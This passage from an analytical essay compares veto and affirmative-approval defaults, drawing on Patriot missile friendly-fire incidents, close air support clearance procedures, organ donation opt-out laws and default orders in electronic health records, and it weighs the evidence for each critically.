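Hawley's accounts differ on what the software got wrong. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017, he wrote that the track was false and the aircraft was in the wrong place at the wrong time. If the later version is right, a more careful check of the track could have shown that there was no missile, but not that a friendly aircraft was in danger. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

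The tactical director could still have terminated the engagement after launch. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because he had not, though the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and the reprimand unwarranted. The default also worked against the director, because the missile kept going unless someone stopped it. Requiring confirmation for the missile to continue might have saved the pilot, but the battery would have lost some real intercepts when confirmation came late.

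### Two engagements out of eleven

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the campaign, nine of them against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft:

share of engagements against friendly aircraft = 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18 percent

The Army considered this unacceptable, but 11 cases are too few to establish an underlying error rate. If the engagements were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent. The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. With 90 missile engagements instead of nine and the same two losses, it would have been about 2 percent, though just as many airmen would have died. The number of friendly flights within reach of a Patriot battery would be a better denominator for judging the danger to aircraft.

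Besides the two losses, there was a near miss within days of the Tornado's destruction, when a Patriot battery locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16 in preparation for firing. According to the Los Angeles Times, the pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, without injuring any soldiers. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had mistaken it for this kind of missile.

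The same newspaper reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so a strict approval rule for shooting at aircraft would have caused no missed strikes. However, requiring approval for aircraft and using automatic mode only for missiles would not have saved the Tornado, which appeared on the crew's screen as a missile. The batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When the default depends on the type of target, a classification error can also put the target under the wrong default.

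### A human at the console

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. To use a veto, the operator has to notice that something is wrong and know enough about the software to distrust it before the missile launches. An operator who can't do this has no real influence over what the system attacks.

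There is considerable evidence that Patriot crews were poorly prepared to question the system's classifications. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley reports that this information was not included in operator training. Operators who did not know that the symbols could be wrong had little reason to question them. After the 1991 war, the Army also gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Its own board of inquiry criticized training that emphasized rote drills over judgment, and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

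This seems to conflict with the RAF board's description of the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but the board added that their training had focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on false alarms. The crew had apparently met the Army's standard, which did not include the training they needed that night.

Hawley's argument also applies to the approval rule. If the crew themselves launched the missile at the Tornado, that loss illustrates his point better than the loss of the F/A-18, because the crew would have had the final decision and still followed the machine.

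Bode and Watts report that since 1987 US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defenses such as Patriot use lethal force, but nobody has defined the term. In automatic mode, Patriot can meet this requirement only if switching the mode on, or the operator not intervening, counts as the decision. Hawley says that in his experience officials have been satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

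There are reasons to be cautious about his analysis. He had argued against using automatic mode on aircraft since the early 1980s, and some of the most important evidence comes from classified reports that outsiders know mainly through his quotations. The two shootdowns also include no better-trained crews for comparison. He writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision. If his pessimism is justified, better training would make the veto rule somewhat safer but could not make operators reliable monitors.

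### The case for automatic fire

Hawley still does not want to abolish the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, having to approve each shot could overwhelm operators. Operators who trust the automation too little can also do harm by interfering with engagements they should leave alone. The Defense Science Board likewise described the largely automatic protocol as a design that heavy missile attacks would require.

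This is the strongest military case for a veto default. A single ballistic missile can create the same shortage of time as the five trucks, and one that gets through may hit a city or a crowded base. Some weapons directives treat defensive systems separately for reasons like these.

The argument for a veto default depends on what else is in the sky. It is very strong for Safeguard, with nuclear warheads at the edge of space, and much weaker for a battery near a busy allied air base. In 2003, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the whole campaign, far from a saturation attack, while allied aircraft flew through the same airspace. The Army used a default suited to the worst case in conditions where it brought less benefit and put more friendly crews at risk.

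Letting Patriot fire without operator approval still brought some benefit, if the intercepts were real. Central Command said Patriot had destroyed all nine missiles it targeted. The Los Angeles Times reported that some experts doubted this, because the military would not release details and the only public evidence was a photograph of one recovered missile. Nobody has shown how many of the nine would have got through if operators had needed to approve each shot.

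A commander could in principle use semi-automatic mode most of the time and switch to automatic when a large attack begins. This would limit the veto rule to the situation that justifies it. But everyone involved would have to know which mode each battery was in, and the tactical director's mistake on 2 April shows how badly this can go wrong under pressure.

### Approval moves up the chain

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to engage anything, even in self-defense. A battery could fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved the shot, which restored affirmative consent but at a higher level.

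A good reason to move the firing decision up the chain of command was that an Air Force controller would normally have a better view of the airspace. The RAF board thought such a view would have made the battery that shot down the Tornado more likely to recognize the aircraft as friendly. But requiring permission adds delay and makes firing depend on communications. A battery with its equipment still in transit would have found it hard to get permission to fire, even at a real missile.

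Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this procedure, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, which meant no more wrongful strikes. Hawley says that, by luck, no more ballistic missiles came either. The campaign therefore didn't show whether the new rule would have let one through. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

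The engineers also replaced the standby workaround. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes a new feature, Weapon Safe, that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It had the same effect as putting launchers in standby, without the drawback, and was in line with the Defense Science Board's recommendation that Patriot move toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. In his letter of the same year, Hawley wrote that the Army was slowly backing away from the fully automatic mode.

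The change did not remove the capability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still lists Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, although the listing does not describe how units are using it.

The Army also changed its training. Crews began to practice incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system about its classifications, though Hawley noted that the courses had not become much longer and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works first and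 automation bias near the bottom. Most said that the Army's emphasis on the consequences of automation bias had ensured that they would not simply give in to the system when deciding whether to fire.

The low ranking for automation bias is only partly reassuring, because it records what soldiers believe about themselves and the most experienced interviewees warned that operators could still rely on the system too much in other ways. Drzymala and colleagues also asked about mode awareness, meaning whether operators know what the system is doing and what it will do next. Some soldiers dismissed this as a problem that training had dealt with. Others thought that poor mode awareness, if left unchecked, could still lead to the loss of a friendly aircraft.

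## Silence as consent in air support requests and coalition targeting

The units that put their Patriot launchers in standby improvised a combination of veto and approval. US forces combine the two deliberately in close air support, where people make every decision. Close air support is air attack on enemy forces so near friendly troops that the aircraft and troops must coordinate in detail. A request can go through because nobody objected, but the pilot normally can't drop a bomb until a controller gives permission.

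The main US manual on the subject is Joint Publication 3-09.3. It first appeared in 1995, and the 2019 edition was current when *Less Is More* (Brady, 2021) described the manual's history. The Marine Corps has its own text, *Offensive Air Support* (2001). A 2018 change altered only gendered terms, so the Marines' published guidance is essentially 25 years old.

### A request that nobody stops

Commanders plan some air support in advance and request the rest as needed. Suppose an infantry battalion comes under fire and wants an immediate air strike. Under joint doctrine, its air control party radios the request straight to the air support operations center, which assigns aircraft. The Marine equivalent is the direct air support center. The brigade and division headquarters between the battalion and the center in the chain of command listen on the same radio net, and either can refuse or change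 the request. The center treats their silence as approval.

The veto rule applies only to the intermediate headquarters. The battalion still has to request air support, and the center still has to find an aircraft and send it.

Much of the time saved comes from broadcasting the request, whatever the default. If the brigade and the division each need two minutes to consider a request, passing it up the chain takes at least four minutes, while broadcasting it to both at once takes two. Requiring both to say "approved" would then add little delay. The veto default also means the center doesn't have to wait for a headquarters that is busy or off the air.

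Treating silence as consent also keeps the radio net clear. During the Philippine campaign of 1945, according to the U.S. Marine Corps, a single radio channel could not carry all the air support traffic, and the Marines had to switch frequencies. By the Vietnam War, aircraft were waiting on runway alert or already in the air. With an aircraft only minutes away, a slow approval would account for more of the total delay.

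A division's silence also settles less than it may seem to, because the request should already fall within limits its superiors have set. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Theater Air-Ground System* (2024), a manual from the US services' joint doctrine center, explains that commanders use plans, orders and special instructions to set out in advance what each part of the system may decide for itself. The joint force commander sets the targeting priorities and the rules of engagement.

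### What makes silence informative

Silence can mean agreement or inattention. How much the center learns from it depends on how likely the headquarters would have been to speak up if something were wrong:

chance of a problem, given silence = q(1 − c) ÷ [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)]

Here q is the share of requests with a problem the headquarters should object to, and c is the chance that it notices such a problem and objects in time. The formula assumes that it never objects to a sound request. Suppose one request in 20 has a problem. If the headquarters catches nine problems out of ten, silence lowers the chance of a problem from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. If it catches half, the chance is still 2.6 percent. If nobody is at the radio, the chance remains 5 percent, although the center hears the same silence in all three cases.

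A monitored net raises c because someone has the job of listening. Training also raises it, since the listener has to recognize that the grid reference in a request is where a neighboring unit has just sent a patrol. The time available matters too, and the veto window may last many minutes because an objection can still stop the mission while the aircraft is on its way. A Patriot crew in automatic mode has only a few seconds.

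If each headquarters has to acknowledge a request, the center can tell one that has no objection from one that isn't listening. Acknowledgment isn't approval, because a headquarters can acknowledge a request at once and go on considering it. But "roger" doesn't show that the listener heard the request correctly. Before an attack, aircrews have to read back the target's elevation and location, along with any restrictions, so that the controller can catch a wrong digit. This kind of readback makes later silence more credible as a sign of consent because it rules out one kind of misunderstanding.

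If silence counts as consent and no acknowledgment is required, a headquarters with a broken radio approves every request by default. This is tolerable early in the process because the immediate result is only that an aircraft takes off or changes course. A mistaken approval at this stage wastes fuel and may deprive another unit of support, but no weapon has been fired yet.

Later checks won't necessarily make up for a division that didn't hear the request, though. The division may know about a patrol that neither the controller nor the pilot has heard of. If the division is off the air, the controller can check the target carefully and still approve an attack on friendly troops.

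### "Cleared hot"

When the aircraft arrives, the default reverses. A joint terminal attack controller, a service member certified to direct air attacks, must give explicit permission before the crew may release a weapon. The controller first tells the crew which of three types of control will apply. The types differ in what the controller must see and in how many attacks one clearance covers.

Under type 1 control, the controller watches both the aircraft and the target. According to U.S. Marine Corps course material, the controller may say "cleared hot" only after seeing the target and judging from the aircraft's position and heading that the weapon will not hit friendly troops. The crew must also have seen the target or a mark showing where it is.

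The same material recommends visual control when the controller faces a language barrier with a coalition crew, lacks confidence in a particular aircraft, or is supporting troops already in contact with the enemy. The Marines ask for a closer check when a misunderstanding is more likely or would do more harm. An operator who presses "approve" on a screen may have no comparable list of things to verify first.

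Type 2 also requires a separate clearance for each attack, but the controller need not see both the aircraft and the target. According to Fighter Sweep, an aviation website, the controller must see one or the other, but joint doctrine allows a controller who can see neither to rely on coordinates or another observer's report. Under both types, the crew calls "in" when it begins its attack run, and the controller answers "cleared hot". If no answer comes, the crew must fly past without releasing weapons.

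The phrase is a safeguard because it has only one meaning. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" wanted only to prepare for a shot, but the order led to a launch. A controller who wants the aircraft to keep coming without yet permitting an attack can say "continue", which does not authorize weapons release.

Type 3 control lets the controller clear several attacks at once by saying "cleared to engage". According to Fighter Sweep, controllers usually use it for targets well away from friendly troops, such as a convoy that will take repeated attacks to destroy. If four aircraft make two attacks each, types 1 and 2 require eight clearances, while type 3 requires one. After that clearance, the crews choose when to attack within their restrictions, and the controller can intervene only to stop them. Type 3 therefore begins with affirmative consent and continues under something close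 to a veto rule.

Under all three types, the controller can call an abort after giving clearance. The whole sequence looks like this:

| Step | Who can decide | If that person says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Request passes up the chain | Intermediate headquarters | The request proceeds |
| Aircraft assigned | Air support center | No aircraft comes |
| Each attack, types 1 and 2 | Controller | No weapon release |
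| First attack, type 3 | Controller | No weapon release |
| Later attacks, type 3 | Controller | The attacks continue |
| After clearance | Controller, by calling an abort | The attack continues |

Whether an abort can still work after release depends on the weapon. A crew guiding a bomb with a laser can move the laser spot to steer the bomb toward empty ground, but a bomb that follows satellite coordinates loaded before release usually cannot be redirected.

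Even with a laser-guided bomb, there is little time. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb released in level flight from 20,000 feet (about 6,100 meters) takes this long to fall:

time = √(2 × 6,100 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 35 seconds

That is about as long as the veto boxes stayed open in the MIT drone simulator. But here the controller has to notice the mistake and tell the crew, and the crew has to move the laser early enough for the bomb to change course. The abort is useful as a last resort but could not replace the clearance.

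The order of the rules fits how reversible each step is, since an aircraft sent by mistake can be called back but a bomb may not be.

### When nobody answers

If a strike requires approval and the approving controller is absent, the strike doesn't happen, which in close air support can leave troops under fire without help. In such emergencies, joint doctrine lets someone who isn't a certified controller talk to the aircraft, while the crew takes on more of the responsibility for checking the attack. This allows another person to approve the strike, but the crew still can't treat an unanswered radio call as permission.

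The person who gives clearance also has formal training. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets mandatory minimum standards for training, certifying and qualifying controllers. Certification makes it more likely that a "cleared hot" reflects a competent check, but it doesn't ensure that every staff officer who could object to a request at an intermediate headquarters has had similar training.

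Affirmative consent can also be a burden where it offers little protection. Brady (2020), a US Air Force attack pilot, gives an example based on a real event in Operation Inherent Resolve, the campaign against the Islamic State. A crew found a column of enemy vehicles with the nearest friendly troops 40 kilometers away. Controllers hundreds of kilometers away told the crew by satellite radio that the strike was approved. They still imposed type 2 control, with attacks 30 seconds apart, and told the crew to expect weapons clearance on the final run.

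The crew therefore needed a second approval for a target its superiors had already approved. Brady considers this a misuse of close air support procedures because there was no risk of hitting friendly troops. He is persuasive about that risk. A controller so far away could add little by watching the aircraft's heading, and losing the satellite link at the wrong moment would have stopped a legitimate attack.

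A late check can protect civilians as well as friendly troops. Civilian vehicles may join a convoy after the first approval, and a controller with live video might see them when the crew does not. The value of the second clearance depends on whether the controller has information the crew lacks. If not, type 3 control would still let the controller abort an attack without making the crew wait for permission each time.

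Brady relies on professional judgment and one incident, and gives no count of convoys that escaped. No public study seems to compare wrongful and missed strikes across the three types of control. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because controllers choose type 1 for the more dangerous situations. Type 1 could have the worst friendly-fire record and still be the safest choice in those situations.

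The evidence on silent approval is no better. A useful record would include how many requests each headquarters heard, how many it refused, and how many unheard requests it would have refused. Without the last figure, a low number of objections could mean either that the requests were good or that nobody was monitoring the radio. The procedure's long use is some evidence that commanders find it workable, but an army can keep a procedure for decades without measuring its errors.

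### National refusals

A coalition strike also has to satisfy the government whose forces carry it out. Countries that lend aircraft to a coalition often place a national representative in its air operations center with a "red card", the authority to refuse a target on the country's behalf. If planners must wait for the representative's agreement, the red card works as an approval rule, even though its name suggests a veto.

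A refusal may also leave the target in danger, because a representative who can speak only for one country's aircraft cannot stop the coalition from assigning the target to another country. This kind of veto is meant only to keep a government from taking part in an attack it considers unlawful.

National limits can also take effect at the end of the process. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Australian aircrew declined to attack a target the Americans had assigned it. Ansley, the New Zealand Herald's Australia correspondent, reported that Australian forces remained strictly under national command. They could not use some weapons in the American arsenal, such as cluster bombs and landmines, and Canberra had said they would refuse to attack vital civilian infrastructure, including key bridges and dams.

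Australia also followed the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed them but never ratified them, although Ansley writes that it had not signed. Two allies with the same information about a target could therefore disagree about whether they were allowed to bomb it.

The Australian refusal came from the crew, not from a red-card holder. An Australian military spokesman said it reflected support for the government's targeting policy "right down to the lowest levels". The crew had to release the weapons themselves, so they could prevent the strike by not attacking, even if they were only unsure about the target. An official with a veto in a distant operations center would have had to object to an ally openly and in time.

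## Organ donation under opt-in and opt-out laws

Organ donation agencies publish figures on what people record, what their families say and how many donors result, but nobody publishes counts of how often a headquarters stays silent about an air support request when it should have objected. Under the simplest opt-in law, doctors may take organs from a dead person only if that person agreed while alive, as under the approval rule. Under an opt-out law, also called presumed or deemed consent, they may take the organs unless the person objected, as under the veto rule. Taking organs from an unwilling person corresponds to a wrongful strike, and losing a willing donor's organs corresponds to a missed strike.

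### One question asked three ways

In 2003 the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published the study that made organ donation the standard example of a default effect. In an online experiment, they asked 161 people to imagine having just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and others read that residents were donors unless they withdrew. Both groups could change their status with a click. The rest saw no default and had to choose. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 42 percent agreed to donate under opt-in, 82 percent under opt-out and 79 percent with no default.

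People who had to choose answered much as people did under opt-out, which suggests that the opt-in default lowered agreement more than the opt-out default raised it. When four in five people would agree anyway, an opt-out default can add few donors. If most people would refuse when asked, it could distort the answer more. Whether a veto default or an affirmative consent rule distorts an operator's choices more may likewise depend on how many nominations the operator would approve without a default.

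The experiment was small. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 54 people, and the three-point difference between opt-out and no default has a margin of error of about 15 points. The 37-point difference between no default and opt-in is much larger than chance would plausibly produce. But the question was hypothetical, and answering it did not register anyone as a donor.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared 11 European countries. Consent averaged about 15 percent in the four opt-in countries and 98 percent in the seven opt-out countries, according to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). The rate was 12 percent in Germany, which had opt-in, and over 99 percent in neighboring Austria, which had opt-out.

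Germans counted as consenting only if they signed up, while Austrians counted unless they objected, so the Austrian figure includes people who had never heard of the law. Like a log of uncanceled strike countdowns, it shows that few people veto, but not that nearly all Austrians wanted to be donors.

### Why people stay with the default

Johnson and Goldstein offered three possible explanations: effort, implied endorsement and the default as a reference point. Keller (2011) likewise attributes the success of opt-out policies to several overlapping causes.

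Changing a default takes effort. A person may have to find and mail a form, and also has to think about dying, which many people would rather put off. In the online experiment a change took one click, so paperwork can't explain that result, although the mental effort of deciding might. For a weapons operator, pressing a button is trivial and most of the effort goes into studying the image, which the operator can avoid under either rule by not responding.

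People may also take the default as advice. If a government makes everyone a donor unless they object, citizens can reasonably infer that officials think donation is the right choice. An operator who sees a countdown already running might infer that commanders expect the strike to go ahead, while one who sees an "approve" button might infer that commanders want a second opinion.

The default can also serve as the reference point for what counts as a loss, and people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. Someone who starts as a donor may see withdrawing as giving up the chance to save a life, while someone who starts as a non-donor may see signing up as giving up an intact body. Similarly, an operator who cancels a strike during a countdown can feel that they are giving up a target they already had.

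Another explanation is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from inaction more mildly than the same harm from action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people whether they would vaccinate a child against a deadly disease if the vaccine itself could kill. Many refused even when the vaccine would cause fewer deaths than the disease.

An operator who approves an attack on a farm truck has plainly done something, whereas one who lets a countdown run out may feel that the machine did it. Omission bias can also discourage strikes, because under the approval rule, doing nothing lets a rocket launcher escape, and the bias makes that more comfortable.

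### The average effect and the dispute about it

Across many kinds of decision, defaults have a large average effect. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Johnson was one of the authors. They found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. A standard conversion turns this into a ratio of odds:

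odds ratio = exp(π × 0.68 ÷ √3) ≈ 3.4

An effect of this size would, for example, raise the share of people choosing an option from 35 to 65 percent when it is made the default. By the same conversion, the gap between 42 and 82 percent in the donation experiment is an effect of about 1.0, so the most famous example has a larger effect than average.

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, and the results of individual studies varied far more. Most found that more people chose an option when it was the default, several found no significant effect, and two found that fewer people chose it. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. They were also larger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo, which supports two of the three original explanations. *The Limits of Defaults* adds that more recent research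 has found smaller and less consistent effects.

The average may also be too high because journals are more likely to publish striking results. The dispute over this is about nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data, corrected for missing studies, and found an average of 0.04, with an interval that included zero.

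That correction does not show that defaults fail, because it averages over very different techniques, and Maier and colleagues allowed that some nudges might work. Mertens and colleagues had found the strongest effects among changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults. It seems safest to treat 0.68 as an upper-end estimate for defaults in general and not to apply it to weapons operators, whom the pooled studies did not test.

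### Did donations rise?

Registering more donors does not necessarily lead to more donations. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out law raised actual donation by about 16 percent, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. This increase is useful but far smaller than the gap between 15 and 98 percent consent.

Other early comparisons had similar results. Abadie and Gay (2006), in *The impact of presumed consent legislation on cadaveric organ donation*, studied 22 countries over ten years and found donation rates roughly 25 to 30 percent higher under presumed consent, after allowing for other influences. Later comparisons are less favorable to opt-out laws. Dallacker and colleagues cite an analysis of the mostly wealthy countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that found no significant difference in deceased donation between the two systems, and significantly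 fewer living donors, such as people who give a kidney, in opt-out countries.

Country rankings can mislead about the effect of opt-out laws. *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* notes that eight of the ten countries with the most deceased donation in 2022 had opt-out systems. But 19 of the 27 European Union members have such systems, so ten members picked at random would include about seven with opt-out. Countries that change the law also tend to hire transplant staff and run publicity campaigns at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute any increase in donation to the default.

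Comparing the same country before and after a switch to opt-out removes many of these differences. Dallacker and colleagues did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, accounting for long-term growth in donation and the COVID-19 pandemic. They estimated that the switch lowered the odds of donation by 1.7 percent, with a 95 percent range from a 6.6 percent drop to a 3.5 percent rise. The data were about 160 times as probable under a model with no policy effect as under a model with one.

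That range excludes the gains in the early cross-country studies, but it may be too narrow because the model treats each person as a separate observation, although the law changed only five times. Dallacker and colleagues identified 39 presumed consent countries and had to leave out 34, mostly because the old data were too poor.

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* compares six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donation rose on average after a switch, but the increase was not statistically significant. The review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) is more favorable to presumed consent, though it too treats the law as one factor among many and recommends spending on the hospital services that recover organs. Together, these studies are compatible with a small benefit from the default and make a large one unlikely.

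### Four British switches

The four nations of the United Kingdom changed their laws at different times, which offers a rough test. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025), from the agency that runs organ donation there, gives the share of conversations with families that ended in consent:

| Nation | Opt-out began | Consent, 2020/21 | Consent, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
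| Wales | December 2015 | 69.1% | 57.2% |
| England | May 2020 | 68.6% | 58.6% |
| Scotland | March 2021 | 73.3% | 63.1% |
| Northern Ireland | June 2023 | 78.9% | 59.0% |

Consent fell by at least ten percentage points in every nation. In Northern Ireland, it had dropped to 64.9 percent in the year before the law changed. The timing suggests that something other than the default caused the decline and that the default was too weak to prevent it.

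Wales's apparent success with soft opt-out was measured against an unusually low year, and consent also rose in the rest of the United Kingdom, which still had opt-in. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation* reports 61.0 percent consent in Wales in the first 18 months, up from 45.8 percent in 2014/15. Consent in the rest of the United Kingdom rose from 58.6 to 63.1 percent.

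England switched to opt-out at the start of the pandemic. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, report that the number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,043 in 2020 and had recovered only to 1,207 by 2025. These totals are a poor test of the law, because they also depend on how many people die in circumstances that allow donation. According to a board paper from NHS Blood and Transplant (2025), the pool of potential donors was 18 percent smaller than before the pandemic.

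One suggested cause of the fall in consent is declining trust in the National Health Service. Jansen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between public opinion of the service and family consent. This is weak evidence, since any two things that decline over the same few years will correlate. Jansen and colleagues also cite a government-commissioned evaluation, which concluded that deemed consent was unlikely to have caused the fall.

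### Asking everyone in the Netherlands

The Dutch law of 2020 combined a default with something close to active choice. Every adult could register a yes, a no or a wish to leave the decision to someone else, and the register recorded those who did not respond as having "no objection". Jansen and colleagues report that by January 2026, 34 percent of residents had registered a yes and 31 percent a no, while 24 percent had "no objection" and 11 percent had left the decision to others.

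Of those who answered yes or no, about 52 percent said yes, far below the 79 percent in Johnson and Goldstein's no-default group. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* recounts a suggestion by Thaler and Sunstein, who popularized nudging, that making people choose could produce as many registrations as presumed consent. The Dutch figures count against this, but they are not a clean test, because opponents had a strong reason to reply, while supporters could rely on the default.

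The Dutch results also show how easily a change of rule can appear to work. Consent among the families whom hospitals approached rose from 42 percent in 2019 to 60 percent in 2021. But hospitals had stopped approaching many families of people registered as a no, so those refusals dropped out of the calculation. Among all potential donors, consent rose only from 33.8 percent before the law to 35.8 percent after it, which was not a significant change. (The published table has the labels of the two periods reversed, as the yearly patient totals show.)

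Even so, the yearly number of consents in intensive care rose by 23 percent, from about 341 to about 420. Most of the increase came from hospitals identifying 16 percent more potential donors. The higher consent rate alone would have raised the number by about 6 percent. Someone who looked only at the number of consents could easily credit the default with the whole increase.

### The family as a second gate

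Registration rates and donation rates differ largely because hospitals still ask the family. British law deems an adult who recorded no decision to have consented, but donation goes ahead only with the family's support. In practice, a veto rule applies to the donor and an approval rule to the family. Before England adopted opt-out, families could already agree to donation by a relative who had never registered, so the new law changed what nurses could tell families more than it changed who decided.

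NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports that deemed consent applied in 1,092 cases in 2025/26, and that families declined to support donation in 602 of them, or 55 percent. When families knew that their relative had decided to donate, almost 90 percent supported it. Family attitudes probably explain part of this difference, because people who register may come from families that already favor donation. But families also seem to treat a recorded yes as much stronger evidence of what the person wanted than the absence of a recorded no. Jansen and colleagues report that many English families saw themselves as the main decision-makers and did not regard deemed consent as their relative's own choice.

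The families have a point, because only 3.9 percent of the British population has registered an objection and inattention probably accounts for much of the remaining silence. Mc Donagh reports in *Almost 65,000 people add names to opt-out register for organ donation* that Ireland's opt-out law took effect on June 17, 2025, and that nearly 65,000 people opted out in just over a year. More than half of them did so in the first ten days, when the law was in the news. People can object at any time for the rest of their lives, but a long veto window doesn't ensure that they think about the question again.

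The family check can prevent a wrongful donation when relatives know of an unregistered objection, but it can also block a donation the person wanted. In 2025/26, 167 British families overruled a decision to donate that their relative had registered or told them about. For the 602 deemed cases, nobody knows how many refusals matched the dead person's wishes, so the figures can't show whether removing the family's veto would prevent more mistakes than it caused.

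NHS Blood and Transplant estimates that the two kinds of refusal prevented about 2,300 transplants, assuming three organs per donor. That estimate is probably too high, because some consents never lead to a donation. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual PDA report* (2025) shows that in 2024/25, 93 percent of consents led to a donation when doctors had diagnosed death from the loss of brain function, but only 73 percent did when death followed the heart stopping. Applying those percentages to the refusals would give about 1,700 to 2,100 transplants.

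Some countries have moved from this "soft" opt-out to a "hard" version, in which the family has no veto. The hard version is closer to a weapon that fires when a countdown ends. All six switching countries in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* began with the soft version, so the evidence on switching from opt-in mainly concerns a veto rule that still includes human approval.

### From donors to weapons operators

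The psychological mechanisms could affect anyone, including weapons operators, but the size of the effect is much less likely to carry over from organ donation. A citizen can ignore the donor register for decades without neglecting a duty, whereas an operator's job is to respond. The students who checked drone images in Reynolds's experiment almost always answered in time, and their accuracy was nearly the same under both rules. Doctors choosing treatments are a closer comparison to operators than citizens choosing whether to register.

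Organ donation also differs from strike approval because it is a matter of personal preference, so a person with no settled view may reasonably be guided by the default. A strike operator has to judge a question of fact, such as whether a truck carries rockets, and a countdown provides no evidence about it. An operator who becomes more willing to strike because a strike is the default has made an error of judgment, even if the truck turns out to be a launcher.

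A donor typically decides once, over years, while an operator may decide hundreds of times with seconds for each decision. Repetition could weaken a default effect, because an operator who has seen several false nominations learns not to treat the next one as advice. It could also strengthen the effect by making silence a habit. Time pressure also leads some operators to stay silent for reasons unrelated to preference, and organ donation research includes no estimate of how often this would happen.

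If target nominations pass by silence but firing still requires approval, the number of nominations will be a poor measure of how many wrongful or missed strikes result, just as the number of registered donors is a poor measure of donations. The person who approves the shot also needs to know how the target got onto the list. British families can distinguish a relative who said yes to donation from one who said nothing, and they respond very differently. An operator whose screen shows only "approved target" can't tell whether someone approved the nomination or no one objected to it.

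## Default orders in electronic health records

In many hospitals, clinicians order drugs, tests and consultations through an electronic health record, the software that stores each patient's history. Hospitals can set defaults in this software, and researchers have tested some of them in randomized trials with thousands of patients, far larger than the drone experiments.

### A signature or a cancellation

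In medicine, "default" can mean two different designs. A pre-filled value is one that the software enters on an order form, such as ten tablets. It works within the approval rule because the pharmacy dispenses nothing until a clinician signs. An automatic order follows the veto rule because the software places the order itself, and the order stands unless a clinician cancels it.

| Design | If the clinician doesn't check the details | If the clinician does nothing |
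|---|---|---|
| Blank field | The clinician still has to enter a value | No order |
| Pre-filled value | The signature approves the default value | No order |
| Automatic order | The order stands | The order stands |

The truck's nomination also had a pre-filled value, the recommended weapon. An operator who approves the strike without considering the weapon has accepted a default, even under the approval rule. Studies of pre-filled values can therefore show how closely people examine what they approve, but not what happens when nobody answers.

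### Generic drugs

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an early version of this design on 255 doctors at four outpatient clinics. When doctors in the intervention group searched for a brand-name drug, the software listed only its generic equivalents. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, reports the results compared with a control group of 51 doctors. Generic prescribing rose by 10.5 percentage points for beta blockers, which treat heart conditions, and by 4 points for statins, which lower cholesterol. The rise of 2.1 points for proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, was not statistically significant.

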